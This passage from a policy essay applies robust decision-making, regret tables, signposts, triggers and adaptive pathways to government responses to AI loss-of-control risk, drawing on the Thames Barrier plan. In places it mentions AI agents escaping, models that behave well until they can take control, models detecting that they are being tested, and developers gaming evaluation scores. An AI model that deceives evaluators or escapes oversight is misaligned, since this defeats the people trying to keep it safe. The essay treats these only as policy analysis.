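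In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (2015), Kalra, Groves and colleagues worked with the utility to test the projects against many combinations of demand and river flow, and considered what would happen if some projects could not be built. They found that even the complete plan would not provide a reliable supply in every future. But the utility could achieve the reliability it needed without building every project, and save 25% of the investment, or more than $600 million.

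The study recommended starting with projects that would be useful in every future and postponing others until conditions required them. Because construction wouldn't be enough in the hardest futures, the study also drew the utility's attention to pricing and reducing demand. This helped win support from the agencies that regulated the utility and controlled its budget.

The $600 million is a planned saving, and it will take decades of weather to find out whether the cheaper plan was good enough. Still, the utility got a practical result without having to determine how the climate would change.

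The utility had several advantages over a minister worried about AI. The most important was that nobody disputed that droughts happen. The utility also had a working model of its rivers and reservoirs, and everyone agreed on what counted as success. People would also see a shortage and could respond to it.

### Three futures and two rules

Suppose a minister uses the method to assess the loss-of-control claim, choosing between three measures and considering three futures: AI proves benign, AI proves dangerous after a timely warning, or AI proves dangerous without one. The numbers in this invented example are losses, so lower is better.

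| Measure | AI proves benign | Dangerous, with warning | Dangerous, without warning | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new measures | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Monitoring and resilience | 10 | 60 | 700 | 450 |
| A halt at the frontier | 200 | 200 | 250 | 200 |

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. If AI proves dangerous without warning, the best choice is the halt, which loses 250. Monitoring and resilience loses 700, so its regret in that future is 450.

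One common rule is to choose the measure with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the halt. Another is to choose the measure that is good enough in the most futures. If "good enough" means a loss under 100, that measure is monitoring and resilience, which meets that threshold in two futures. Having no new measures meets it in one, and the halt meets it in none.

If the minister decides that AI could not become dangerous without warning and drops that future from the analysis, the largest regret for monitoring and resilience falls from 450 to 10, while the halt's stays at 200. Both rules then favour monitoring and resilience.

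So "robust" can mean several things, and anyone who calls a policy robust should say which rule they used. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness Metrics* that different measures of robustness can rank the same options differently. But in this example the choice of rule matters only if the table includes the catastrophe that comes without warning, and the two sides disagree about whether it belongs there. Yudkowsky and Soares would insist on including it, while Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu would want a good reason to include it.

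In the table, the halt has a lower average loss than monitoring and resilience only if the chance of an unwarned catastrophe is above roughly 24% to 30%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. The regret rule does not use probabilities, so it would select the halt even if that chance were one in a million.

A commenter on *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a forum post recommending these methods, objected to the regret rule for a similar reason. They called it "fanatically worst case-focused" and worried that following it could mean giving up an enormous benefit or ignoring bad outcomes that are far more likely. This is a little unfair, because giving up a benefit also counts as regret. If a halt meant losing 500 rather than 200 in the future where AI proves benign, monitoring and resilience would be the choice under the rule.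 But the commenter is right that the rule doesn't account for how likely each future is.

Monitoring and resilience does badly only when there is no warning, so an analyst using Robust Decision Making would next add something that works without one, such as limits on the riskiest training runs. If the revised measure lost 60, 90 and 400 in the three futures, its largest regret would be 150, the smallest of any measure, and its loss would still be under 100 in two futures, so both sides might accept it. However, the 400 is an assumption about how well the limits would work, and someone who expects a sudden escape may think they would barely help.

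### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examined robust satisficing, the rule that people should prefer whichever option gives good enough results across the widest range of futures. They judged it on theory because methods that use it are too new to have a track record with decisions whose results take decades to appear.

Robust satisficing is attractive because a policy can be the best one according to someone's best guess and disastrous according to other guesses that fit the evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine a committee in which each member holds one set of probabilities that the evidence allows. Under some decision rules, one or two extreme members decide for everyone, whereas robust satisficing depends on how many members would find the result acceptable.

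Counting futures is also the rule's main weakness. To say that a measure does well in "most" futures, someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. Weighting them equally looks very much like giving them equal probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid. In the loss table, monitoring and resilience is good enough in two of three futures. If someone split the unwarned catastrophe into a sudden escape and a slow, concealed one, the same measure would be good enough in only two of four, although nothing about the world had changed.

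Mogensen and Thorstad's possible reply is that no member of the committee might be right, because the correct response to vague evidence is a vague opinion, which the committee represents as a whole. Counting members would then be different from estimating the chance that each one is right. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they think the objection is harder to avoid when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen. Since analysts usually count futures, this seems to me a serious problem for anyone who treats the count as decisive.

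Lempert and his colleagues can answer that they don't treat it as one. They present their method as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to think about. Helgeson similarly says that the field's methods mostly help people set up a decision and often have no clear rule for making it. That answers the objection, but it leaves the minister without a recommendation.

Mogensen and Thorstad also use an analogy with elections to defend settling for "good enough" rather than counting how often each option is the best. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. This is less likely if people vote for every option they find acceptable. Policies are especially prone to vote splitting because anyone can divide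 one policy into many slightly different versions.

The same argument counts against regret. An option's regret depends on what else is on the list, so adding an option that nobody wants can change which of the others the regret rule picks. Suppose someone adds to the loss table a crash programme to speed up AI, which brings a gain of 300 if AI proves benign and losses of 600 and 1,000 in the dangerous futures. Its largest regret is 750, so the rule would not choose it. But it raises the halt's regret in the benign future from 200 to 500, and the rule switches from the halt to monitoring and resilience, whose largest regret is still 450.

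For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, such as keeping the loss below a stated amount. RAND argued for using regret because decision-makers don't want their choice to look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that matters much less. They add that a catastrophe is bad whether or not anyone could have done better. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if it had become unavoidable.

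I find this convincing for risks like loss of control, but we still have to decide how much loss is acceptable. With a limit of 100, the loss table favours monitoring and resilience. With a limit of 300, which might be a better match for "no catastrophe", only the halt passes in all three futures. Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have settled the question, and they think other voting methods, with no cut-off for what counts as acceptable, might be even better.

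### Choosing the futures

If so much depends on the list of futures, people need a non-arbitrary way to draw it up. The forum commenter pointed out that dropping the least likely disasters is arbitrary too, because someone has to decide what counts as plausible. The post's author accepted this but thought there were better answers than giving up.

Analysts can keep looking for futures that would change the recommendation. After Robalino and Lempert had compared their policies on a manageable set of futures, the remaining step was to search the full range of assumptions for counterexamples. This search can catch futures that the initial set happened to miss, but not those that nobody included in the range.

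The choice of scenarios may also matter less than people fear. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) tested different ways of choosing scenarios on the Lake Problem, a standard exercise in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake that could suddenly deteriorate. The choice had a large effect on how robust each option appeared but a fairly small effect on how the options ranked. That is encouraging for similar problems, but the study covers only one case. It also provides little evidence about disputes over whether to include an entirely different kind of future, and including one reversed the ranking in the loss table.

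A stricter answer is to consider only futures based on published models. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, did this for climate policy. They built 100 models from components in the published literature, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret brought net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than under a policy that treated every model as equally likely.

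The reason for the hurry was that emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much too little. The highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about those models, but people can examine the data behind them.

Nobody has a comparable set of models for loss of control. If we considered only futures that have published models backed by data, we would leave out a catastrophe that comes without warning, and arguably the benign future too. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson have explained why rigorous models of the danger might be missing even if the danger is real, so I don't think the lack of models is a good reason to exclude that catastrophe.

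The people affected can also choose the futures together. Robust Decision Making encourages analysts to include futures that match each group's view of the world. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that working out solutions together can repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. For AI, this would mean including a future whenever a serious party to the dispute can give reasons for it, and reporting the results with and without it.

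That rule has to apply to everybody, because a minister who considers only the futures one side fears will get the answer that side prefers. Critics of a halt could add a future in which careful countries stop and a reckless one takes over. If the losses there were 300 with no new measures, 200 with monitoring and resilience, and 900 with a halt, the halt's largest regret would rise to 700, and a minister using the regret rule would choose monitoring and resilience.

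### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-developed case for something like the middle row of the loss table. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a normal technology, they recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose main harms included inequality.

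They object to licences for developers and bans on publishing model weights partly on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need more and more surveillance to keep such a policy working. They also think restrictions make society fragile. If everyone relies on a few companies' models, a flaw in one of them affects a huge number of users. And if the restrictions fail, people who trusted them may not have built any other defences.

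They sort the measures they prefer into four groups:

- **General strength of society:** protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **The ability to respond:** research on risks, technical expertise in government, openness from developers and international cooperation.
- **Direct defences:** early warning systems, protection against known threats, and help for defenders who want to use AI, for instance to find flaws in their own software.
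- **Spreading AI and its oversight widely:** competition between developers, open models and several regulators rather than one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the measures in the first three groups would help however AI develops. They admit that spreading AI widely is an exception, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

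They have identified the condition in which part of their programme would fail, which is close to what Robust Decision Making requires and is something advocates of a policy rarely do. But changing course would be difficult once a model's weights are public. A cautious version of their programme might therefore start with competition between developers and with multiple regulators, both of which are easier to reverse.

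The other three groups include many measures that people worried about AI risk already want. Better defences could also make some AI escapes harder. Stronger security would have been a sensible precaution against the Hugging Face break-in, whether the underlying cause was a misaligned goal or a careless company.

### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, but mainly because they are worried about war. They start from the danger of an all-out race for artificial general intelligence. If governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they may take enormous risks to win or to stop someone else from winning.

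Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that can survive a nuclear attack has less reason to panic and fire first. They propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They say it is not a plan to win the AI race or to slow it down.

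Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy and Narayanan and Kapoor's programme are both meant to work across many futures. Rideout is about hostile states, while Narayanan and Kapoor's essay covers accidents and misuse by criminals as well as arms races. Frelinger and Mueller also treat AGI as something to prepare for, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Both pairs recommend resilience despite these different expectations, which is a good sign for it.

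Others at RAND have proposed variations. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance between the United States and China, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive lead over rivals, and explores this in four scenarios with intermediate levels of harm from AI. Such scenarios are useful for ordinary accidents, but they can't show how a strategy would perform if the harm were too great to recover from.

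### Can resilience help after an escape?

Resilience relies partly on recovery, but the loss-of-control prediction is that people would never recover control. Hospitals with better computer security and a government with a good response plan might delay an escaped system. But if the system could defeat humanity, a delay would help only if people used it to stop the system while they still could.

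Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that the loss table understates the loss under monitoring and resilience when there is no warning, and that the figure should be close to 1,000 instead of 700. The proposed international agreement to prevent superintelligence relies on a similar judgment. People who hold this view think stronger defences cannot substitute for not building the system.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that if the United States races China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". He is criticising the "entente" strategy, in which democracies try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI. But if he is right, his argument is also a problem for Rideout. Rideout doesn't restrict the pace of development, so the race would continue, and a country that survived everything its rivals did could still lose control of its own system.

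Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise because they expect people to keep control of advanced AI. If they are right, the future in which resilience fails won't occur.

Resilience would be most valuable in the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues expect, when AI systems could do great damage but people could still win. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of what people would need then. It reports on a RAND exercise with a crisis scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The participants wanted the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis began. These measures would each cost far less than a halt, and they would be hard to improvise.

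I think the case for the cheaper parts of this programme is strong on almost any view, but someone who sees a substantial chance that an AI will escape irreversibly and without warning also needs measures that make escape less likely.

### How far anyone has taken this for AI

Nobody seems to have published a full Robust Decision Making analysis of policies against loss of control. Several people on AI safety forums have proposed one, but their proposals don't include results. A typical suggestion is to simulate governments, companies and users as separate agents across tens of thousands of futures, then look for groups of futures in which a policy fails.

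RAND has come closest with exercises that use people instead of computer models. Girven reports that his team ran 52 sessions in one year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each session used one of nine AGI crisis scenarios, and the aim was to prepare for crises rather than predict them. Such sessions can reveal that a government has no plan, or that two agencies each expect the other to act. But nine scenarios are far fewer than the 1,611 futures in the carbon tax study, and players can't repeat a crisis hundreds of times with one assumption changed.

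RAND has also published a mathematical model of the race to AGI that lets policymakers compare strategies under different views of the benefits of being first and of the risks, including uncontrolled AGI. Gan's model of pauses in AI development resembles the search for failures because it gave people a condition to investigate, the productivity of safety research. But it varied a few assumptions within one account of how AI progresses, and a robust analysis would compare several accounts.

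*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of trying to predict which one will happen. It adds that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. Response plans and better computer security probably work in both, but a halt designed for the worst future would still be expensive if AI proved benign.

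A small example shows what such a model could contribute. Suppose a dangerous ability arrives between one and six doublings of AI capability after the first clear warning, and each doubling takes between one and seven months. In whole numbers, that gives 42 combinations. A government that needs 12 months to respond would act in time in 22 of them, and one that needs 3 months would act in time in 39. The slower government fails in all six cases where doublings take one month, and in five of the six where they take two.

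The slow government succeeds in 52% of the combinations, but that isn't its probability of success, because the combinations aren't assumed to be equally likely. The results show that faster responses would help across most of the range, and that the speed of AI progress is worth measuring. A larger model could add the chance that developers miss an incident, the time a court case takes, or how quickly rivals catch up.

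It is harder to represent what happens once a system is trying to escape. Robust Decision Making doesn't require a proven model, but it does need some connection between each measure and its results. For an escape that came without warning, the modeller would have to invent that connection, and running the model ten thousand times would not add any evidence for it. In the small example, leaving no time between the warning and the danger would make every response too late, however fast the government was.

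## Planning in stages with signposts and triggers

A government can adopt its measures in stages. It can take the cheap steps now, prepare the expensive ones, and agree beforehand on what would make it go ahead with them. Such a plan needs signposts, which people measure regularly to check whether the plan's assumptions still hold, and triggers, which are the values at which an agreed action begins. A good trigger allows for the lead time, which is the time between deciding on a measure and its taking effect.

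People who disagree about AI risk may find it easier to agree on triggers for future action than on what to do today. A sceptic who thinks a trigger will never be met gives up little by agreeing to it, and people who are worried get a commitment to act if it is met, without having to convince the sceptics first.

### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Around the end of the Cold War, RAND was helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating from trends, which helped little once the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method RAND developed instead.

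Planners start from an existing plan and ask what has to be true for it to work. They list the assumptions whose failure would force them to change the plan significantly, then pick out those that could plausibly fail within the planning period, even if failure seems unlikely. For example, the Army had assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and planners would not have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most plausible way for that to end.

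For each vulnerable assumption, planners choose signposts and define two kinds of action. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if failure would be welcome. Hedging actions are preparations for its failure. For example, people planning a picnic can't prevent rain, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves.

Suppose a minister plans to rely on monitoring and resilience, and so assumes that developers will notice within days if one of their agents escapes. That assumption already looks doubtful, since OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. One signpost could be the share of known escapes that developers discovered themselves. Funding monitoring research would be a shaping action, and arranging with cloud companies how to cut off an escaped agent would be a hedge.

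Dewar and colleagues want every signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, and think ambiguity is usually the harder problem. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention wouldn't establish that this was happening, and even intervention in three of the next four conflicts would leave room for doubt, so somebody has to judge how many are enough. Signposts for new weapons technology were clearer, because an army has to demonstrate a new system before fielding it, and experts know roughly how long that takes.

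Dewar and colleagues also retell a success story from the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform off Norway. The investment depended on gas prices staying high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of the market. Shell's planners thought a political thaw could end that limit. They listed possible reformers whose rise would be a sign of a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

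This example illustrates a signpost well but is weak evidence that signposts work, since people are more likely to retell the cases where they did. Dewar and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a planning method works by watching a single plan without a competing plan to compare it with.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Dynamic Adaptive Planning, which the policy analyst Warren Walker and others developed from 2001, attaches a response to each trigger before the plan begins, so that officials don't spend a year arguing about what to do after an assumption fails. When a trigger is reached, they might correct the plan, defend it against a new threat, or take advantage of an opportunity. If the basic assumptions have failed, they make a new plan.

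The minister could decide, for example, that if developers themselves discover fewer than 80% of known escapes over six months, the law will require outside monitoring of their systems. If they discover nearly all of them for two years, the ministry will relax its reporting rules. Writing down both conditions makes it harder for either side to claim later that every result supports its case for more or less regulation.

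Dynamic Adaptive Planning works best when officials can keep a basic plan going by adjusting it. But some measures eventually stop working no matter how much officials adjust them. For example, people can only build a sea wall so high.

### Mapping when each measure runs out

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues dealt with this in 2013 by combining signposts with a map of measures, a method they called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. The map looks like a metro map, and *Decision-making in our uncertain world* (Curran, Wreford and Logan, 2023), a guide for planners in New Zealand, explains how to draw it.

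The map's horizontal axis is the condition that is changing, such as sea level. Each measure is a horizontal line that ends where the measure stops being adequate. Vertical lines connect it to other measures that could take over. Any route across the map is an adaptive pathway, a planned sequence of measures with the conditions for moving from one to the next. Because the axis shows sea level rather than time, planners need to agree on what effects the sea would have at a given height, but not on when it will reach that height.

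In the guide's example, a stretch of coast could not tolerate a sea-level rise of 0.8 metres. The alternatives take time to build, so the community has to decide on one by the time the sea has risen 0.5 metres, which is the trigger. It also needs time to consult people and compare the alternatives, so it starts doing so at 0.2 metres, which the guide calls a signal.

Curran and colleagues advise against committing to a whole pathway at the start, because that gives up the flexibility the map provides. Planners protecting the city centre beside New Zealand's Hutt River shortlisted three measures, which made six pathways, and ruled out one option as too costly in the short term. They chose another, to be reviewed after ten years or as soon as a trigger is reached. Possible triggers include heavier rainfall and a decline in how well residents cope with repeated floods, so a trigger doesn't have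 to be a physical measurement.

A map for AI might put the capability of the best systems on the horizontal axis and show each measure as a line. The line for voluntary testing would end where a developer could no longer rule out that its model could escape. Other lines would lead from it to compulsory outside testing or to limits on training. To draw the map, each side would have to say where it thinks a measure stops being good enough.

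### How London plans for a rising sea

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that shuts storm tides out of central London. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, and its partners published a plan for the estuary. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but could be adapted to a rise of 2.7 metres.

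The plan has ten signposts, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes, and how many people and buildings need protection. The Environment Agency checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), which summarises the first ten years of monitoring, found that the sea at the mouth of the estuary rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018.

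One limit in the plan is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Engineers can't maintain the gates while they are in use, so a barrier that closes too often becomes less reliable. Higher river walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides. The agency therefore predicts when closures will reach 50 a year and sets a deadline for raising the walls. Reviews can move the deadlines, but the planned heights stay the same, so if the sea rises faster, people build the same walls sooner.

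The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what the first full review changed:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to improve or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the improved or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

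The review planned for the highest rate of sea-level rise in the latest national projections, and a faster rise means walls are needed sooner. But the deadline for choosing a barrier moved earlier because the agency now expects planning and approval to take longer. The barrier's completion date is still 2070. The agency also now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream defences, up from 5. The deadline for those defences hasn't changed, so planning that could have started in 2035 has to start between 2025 and 2030.

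The Environment Agency is also hedging between options for the Thames Barrier. Four of them have very similar costs and benefits but need different sites. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the agency will need rights to the land for all four until it chooses one.

In August 2026 the IET, a British engineering institution, relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials expect to have to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060, earlier than planned, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, says the officials told ministers that the gates are closing more often than anyone anticipated. If a new barrier takes 30 years from the decision, as the plan's deadlines of 2040 and 2070 imply, a replacement by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and a replacement by 2050 would have required one by 2020. According to PreventionWeb's *How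 protected is London from flooding?*, the existing barrier took about as long, 31 years from the North Sea flood that prompted it.

The agency already had a signpost, because it had been counting closures all along, so the weak point was probably the forecast. The agency predicted future closures from the average height of the spring tides, which leaves out the flow of the river. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times because heavy rain was coming down the river while surges came up it. The Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* (2023) says that the barrier now closes more often than it would under its original operating procedures, and that continuing to close it this often would make it less reliable.

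The Thames plan also relies heavily on models, and a minister who wanted to copy it for AI would have no such models to use. If the sea kept rising at 3.6 millimetres a year, it would rise only about 30 centimetres between 2018 and 2100. The plan prepares for far more because physics gives good reason to expect the rise to speed up.

### How early a trigger has to be

If the thing being measured grows steadily, the trigger is

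limit − growth rate × lead time

On a coast with a limit of 0.8 metres, where the sea rises 3.6 millimetres a year and new defences take 30 years, the sea will rise about 0.11 metres during the work. The trigger should therefore be about 0.69 metres. But if the rise speeds up to 10 millimetres a year as soon as work starts, the sea will reach the limit after about 11 years, 19 years before the defences are ready. Curran and colleagues suggest a cautious solution, using the worst-case projection to convert lead times into sea levels. At 10 millimetres a year, the trigger would be 0.5 metres.

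If the quantity doubles every *d* months instead, the trigger is

limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ *d*)

With a doubling time of four months, a measure that needs a year to take effect has to start at an eighth of the limit, because three more doublings will happen in that time. A measure that needs two years has to start at a sixty-fourth. If officials also learn of each result two months late, the 12-month lead time becomes 14 months, and the trigger falls from an eighth of the limit to about an eleventh.

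The study that the UN panel cited found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before agents can complete tasks that would take a person 320 hours, or eight working weeks, a limit invented for this example. The table shows the task length that should set off the trigger.

| Lead time, including delays | Trigger if task length doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
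| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 160 hours | 215 hours |
| 12 months | 40 hours | 98 hours |
| 14 months | 28 hours | 80 hours |
| 24 months | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| 36 months | 38 minutes | 9 hours |

The bottom row roughly describes a legislature that needs three years to pass a law and put it into effect. To be ready for agents that can do two months' work, it would have to begin when agents could do less than an hour's work, or at best about a day's. Those agents would look harmless, and a sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone was drafting a law about them.

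Getting the doubling time wrong also mistimes the trigger. A government that assumes seven months and has a 12-month lead time will set the trigger at 98 hours. If the true figure is four months, agents will reach the limit in just under seven months, five months before the safeguard is ready. A government that assumes four months when the true figure is seven will start nine months earlier than it needed to.

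The interval between measurements matters for the same reason. The Environment Agency can check its signposts every five years because the sea rises only a couple of centimetres in that time. If a government tested AI systems every six months, a system could pass the trigger just after one test and nobody would know until the next. A 12-month lead time therefore becomes 18 months, and with a four-month doubling time the trigger drops to about 1/23 of the limit.

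### False alarms and missed signals

Real measurements are noisy, so a trigger can go off when nothing is wrong or fail to go off when something is. The barrier's 50 closures in 2013–14 seemed to reach the plan's limit. But the barrier was close to its 200th closure in early 2021, and RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the *Financial Times* report, puts the total at just over 220 in August 2026. That is roughly five closures a year. A trigger set at 50 closures in a single year would have gone off because of one extraordinary winter.

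Averaging over several years prevents this but slows the response. Suppose closures jumped from 5 to 60 a year and stayed there. A ten-year average wouldn't pass 50 until the ninth year, while a three-year average would pass it in the third. The three-year average would also have stayed below 50 in the winter of 2013–14, but two very bad winters in a row could push it past 50. According to RIA Novosti, officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. If they are right, a ten-year average would be far too slow.

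The same trade-off applies to tests of AI systems. As an invented example, suppose that dangerous models score 60 on average on some test and safe ones score 40, and that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10.

| Score that sets off the trigger | Dangerous models missed | Safe models that set it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
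| 60 | 50% | 2% |

Lowering the trigger catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. Only a better test can reduce both errors. If scores varied half as much, a trigger of 50 would miss 2% of dangerous models and go off for 2% of safe ones.

When danger is rare, most alarms from a sensitive trigger will be false. If one model in twenty is dangerous, about one in eleven alarms from a trigger of 40 will be correct. This might be acceptable if the response is a week of extra testing and the danger is an irreversible escape. But after seven or eight false alarms, the people who have to respond may stop taking them seriously, and then they will miss real dangers as well.

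Separate triggers for minor and major responses help with this. A score of 40 could lead to more testing and a score of 60 to a ban on release. The signal and trigger in the New Zealand guide work similarly, since a community wastes much less by consulting people too early than by building too early.

For sea level, planners can use tide records and projections to estimate the risk that a trigger will lead them to act too early or too late. Scott Stephens, Rob Bell and Judy Lawrence did this for New Zealand in 2018, using triggers based on how many floods reach a certain height within a monitoring period. They found that communities can design triggers that give enough warning with high confidence, but that it is hard to avoid sometimes acting too soon, even with a danger this slow and well measured. With AI, nobody has the records to calculate either risk, and a government that insists on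 no false alarms is probably accepting a high chance of missing a real danger.

Some signposts stay unclear for years. The Environment Agency found that flows in the Thames were increasing, but after ten years of monitoring it still couldn't tell whether the change was lasting or due to chance. That delay is tolerable for a plan that runs to 2100, but if AI capabilities double every four months, they will double thirty times in ten years.

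### When signposts fail

Dewar and colleagues use a short test to decide whether an action can wait. Planners first ask whether they will get a warning that the assumption is failing. If they expect one, they ask whether it will leave enough time to act. If they don't, they ask whether they could still act quickly enough after the assumption has failed. If they would not have enough time, they should consider acting now.

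If the failure is an irreversible loss of control, only a warning beforehand can help. Signposts can't provide that warning if the danger has no measurable precursor, as when a system behaves well until it is able to take control. The dangerous and safe models in the table of scores would then have the same average, and no choice of trigger could separate them.

Signposts can also fail because somebody has a reason to distort them. Dewar and colleagues worried about enemies sending false messages, and preferred signposts that are difficult to fake. A tide gauge is very difficult to fake. A score on an AI test is much easier to distort, since the developer may train the model on similar problems and the model may detect that it is being tested. The problem gets worse if the score triggers a response the developer wants to avoid, because the developer then gains by staying just below the trigger.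 A company's report that an AI agent has broken into its systems is harder for the developer to influence, but it arrives later.

Third, a plan can fail because growth outpaces every available response. Curran and colleagues would use pathways only where people can put the next measure in place before conditions overtake it. In the doubling formula, a long lead time can put the trigger below the level that systems have already reached. The government can then no longer wait for that trigger, and adding signposts won't change that.

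The method also fits AI imperfectly because pathways work best with one uncertain condition that moves in one direction, like sea level. AI capability mostly rises, but the ability to control AI may improve or get worse, and the danger depends on both. A capability trigger could therefore go off when better safeguards have made that capability safe, or fail to go off when a known safeguard stops working. Tracking capability and safeguards separately would help, but it would make the plan more complicated.

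A plan made today also can't bind whoever is in office when its trigger is met. Curran and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of funding measures that nobody has chosen yet. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that stricter controls on government use of AI should activate automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. Officials then couldn't quietly ignore the trigger, but a false alarm would also activate the controls, and a legislature could still repeal the rule. AI developers' if-then commitments, which promise a stated measure if a system is found to have a stated capability, face the same problem when keeping the promise becomes expensive.

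### Acting without a reliable trigger

A government without a reliable trigger can act on an early, weak indicator. For example, it might require outside monitoring as soon as agents can copy themselves to another computer in a test, rather than waiting for an agent to do so on its own. Many alarms from early indicators will be false, so this approach suits measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, but not a halt to AI development.

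Preparing now to shorten the lead time is often better, because it lets the government wait for stronger evidence without losing protection. Suppose it takes 12 months to set up a testing body and write its rules, but only 4 months to put it to work once it exists. With a doubling time of four months and the invented limit of 320 hours, a government that sets up the body in advance can move its trigger from 40 hours to 160. That gives it eight more months to learn whether the costly part of the measure is necessary. Securing land for several possible barriers gives London extra time in the same way.

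Preparation also has drawbacks. Land along the Thames is in great demand, and most of the sites the agency secures will turn out to be unnecessary. A legislature could pass an emergency power over AI that takes effect only when a trigger is met, but officials might be tempted to use it for something else. The law would be safer if it stated what the power covers, who decides whether the trigger has been met, and how a developer can challenge that decision.

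Preparing also helps only if there will be some warning. If there may be none, or if the trigger has already passed, the remaining option is to adopt a protective measure without waiting for a trigger. Signposts can still help decide when to lift it. A government could limit the riskiest training runs from the start and agree in advance on what would lift the limits, such as monitors that catch 99% of the sabotage that outside testers plant, across three successive generations of models. Developers would then have a reason to produce the evidence, but also a reason to make the test easy, so the testers would have to be independent of them.

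## How trigger-based plans for AI have worked so far

AI companies have had plans with triggers since 2023, and at least two of those triggers have fired. Most of the plans are if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the general form. If an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even building the model until they are. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try this voluntarily and that regulators might later enforce a version that worked.

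### What a commitment has to contain

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from misusing it. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't even keep the model.

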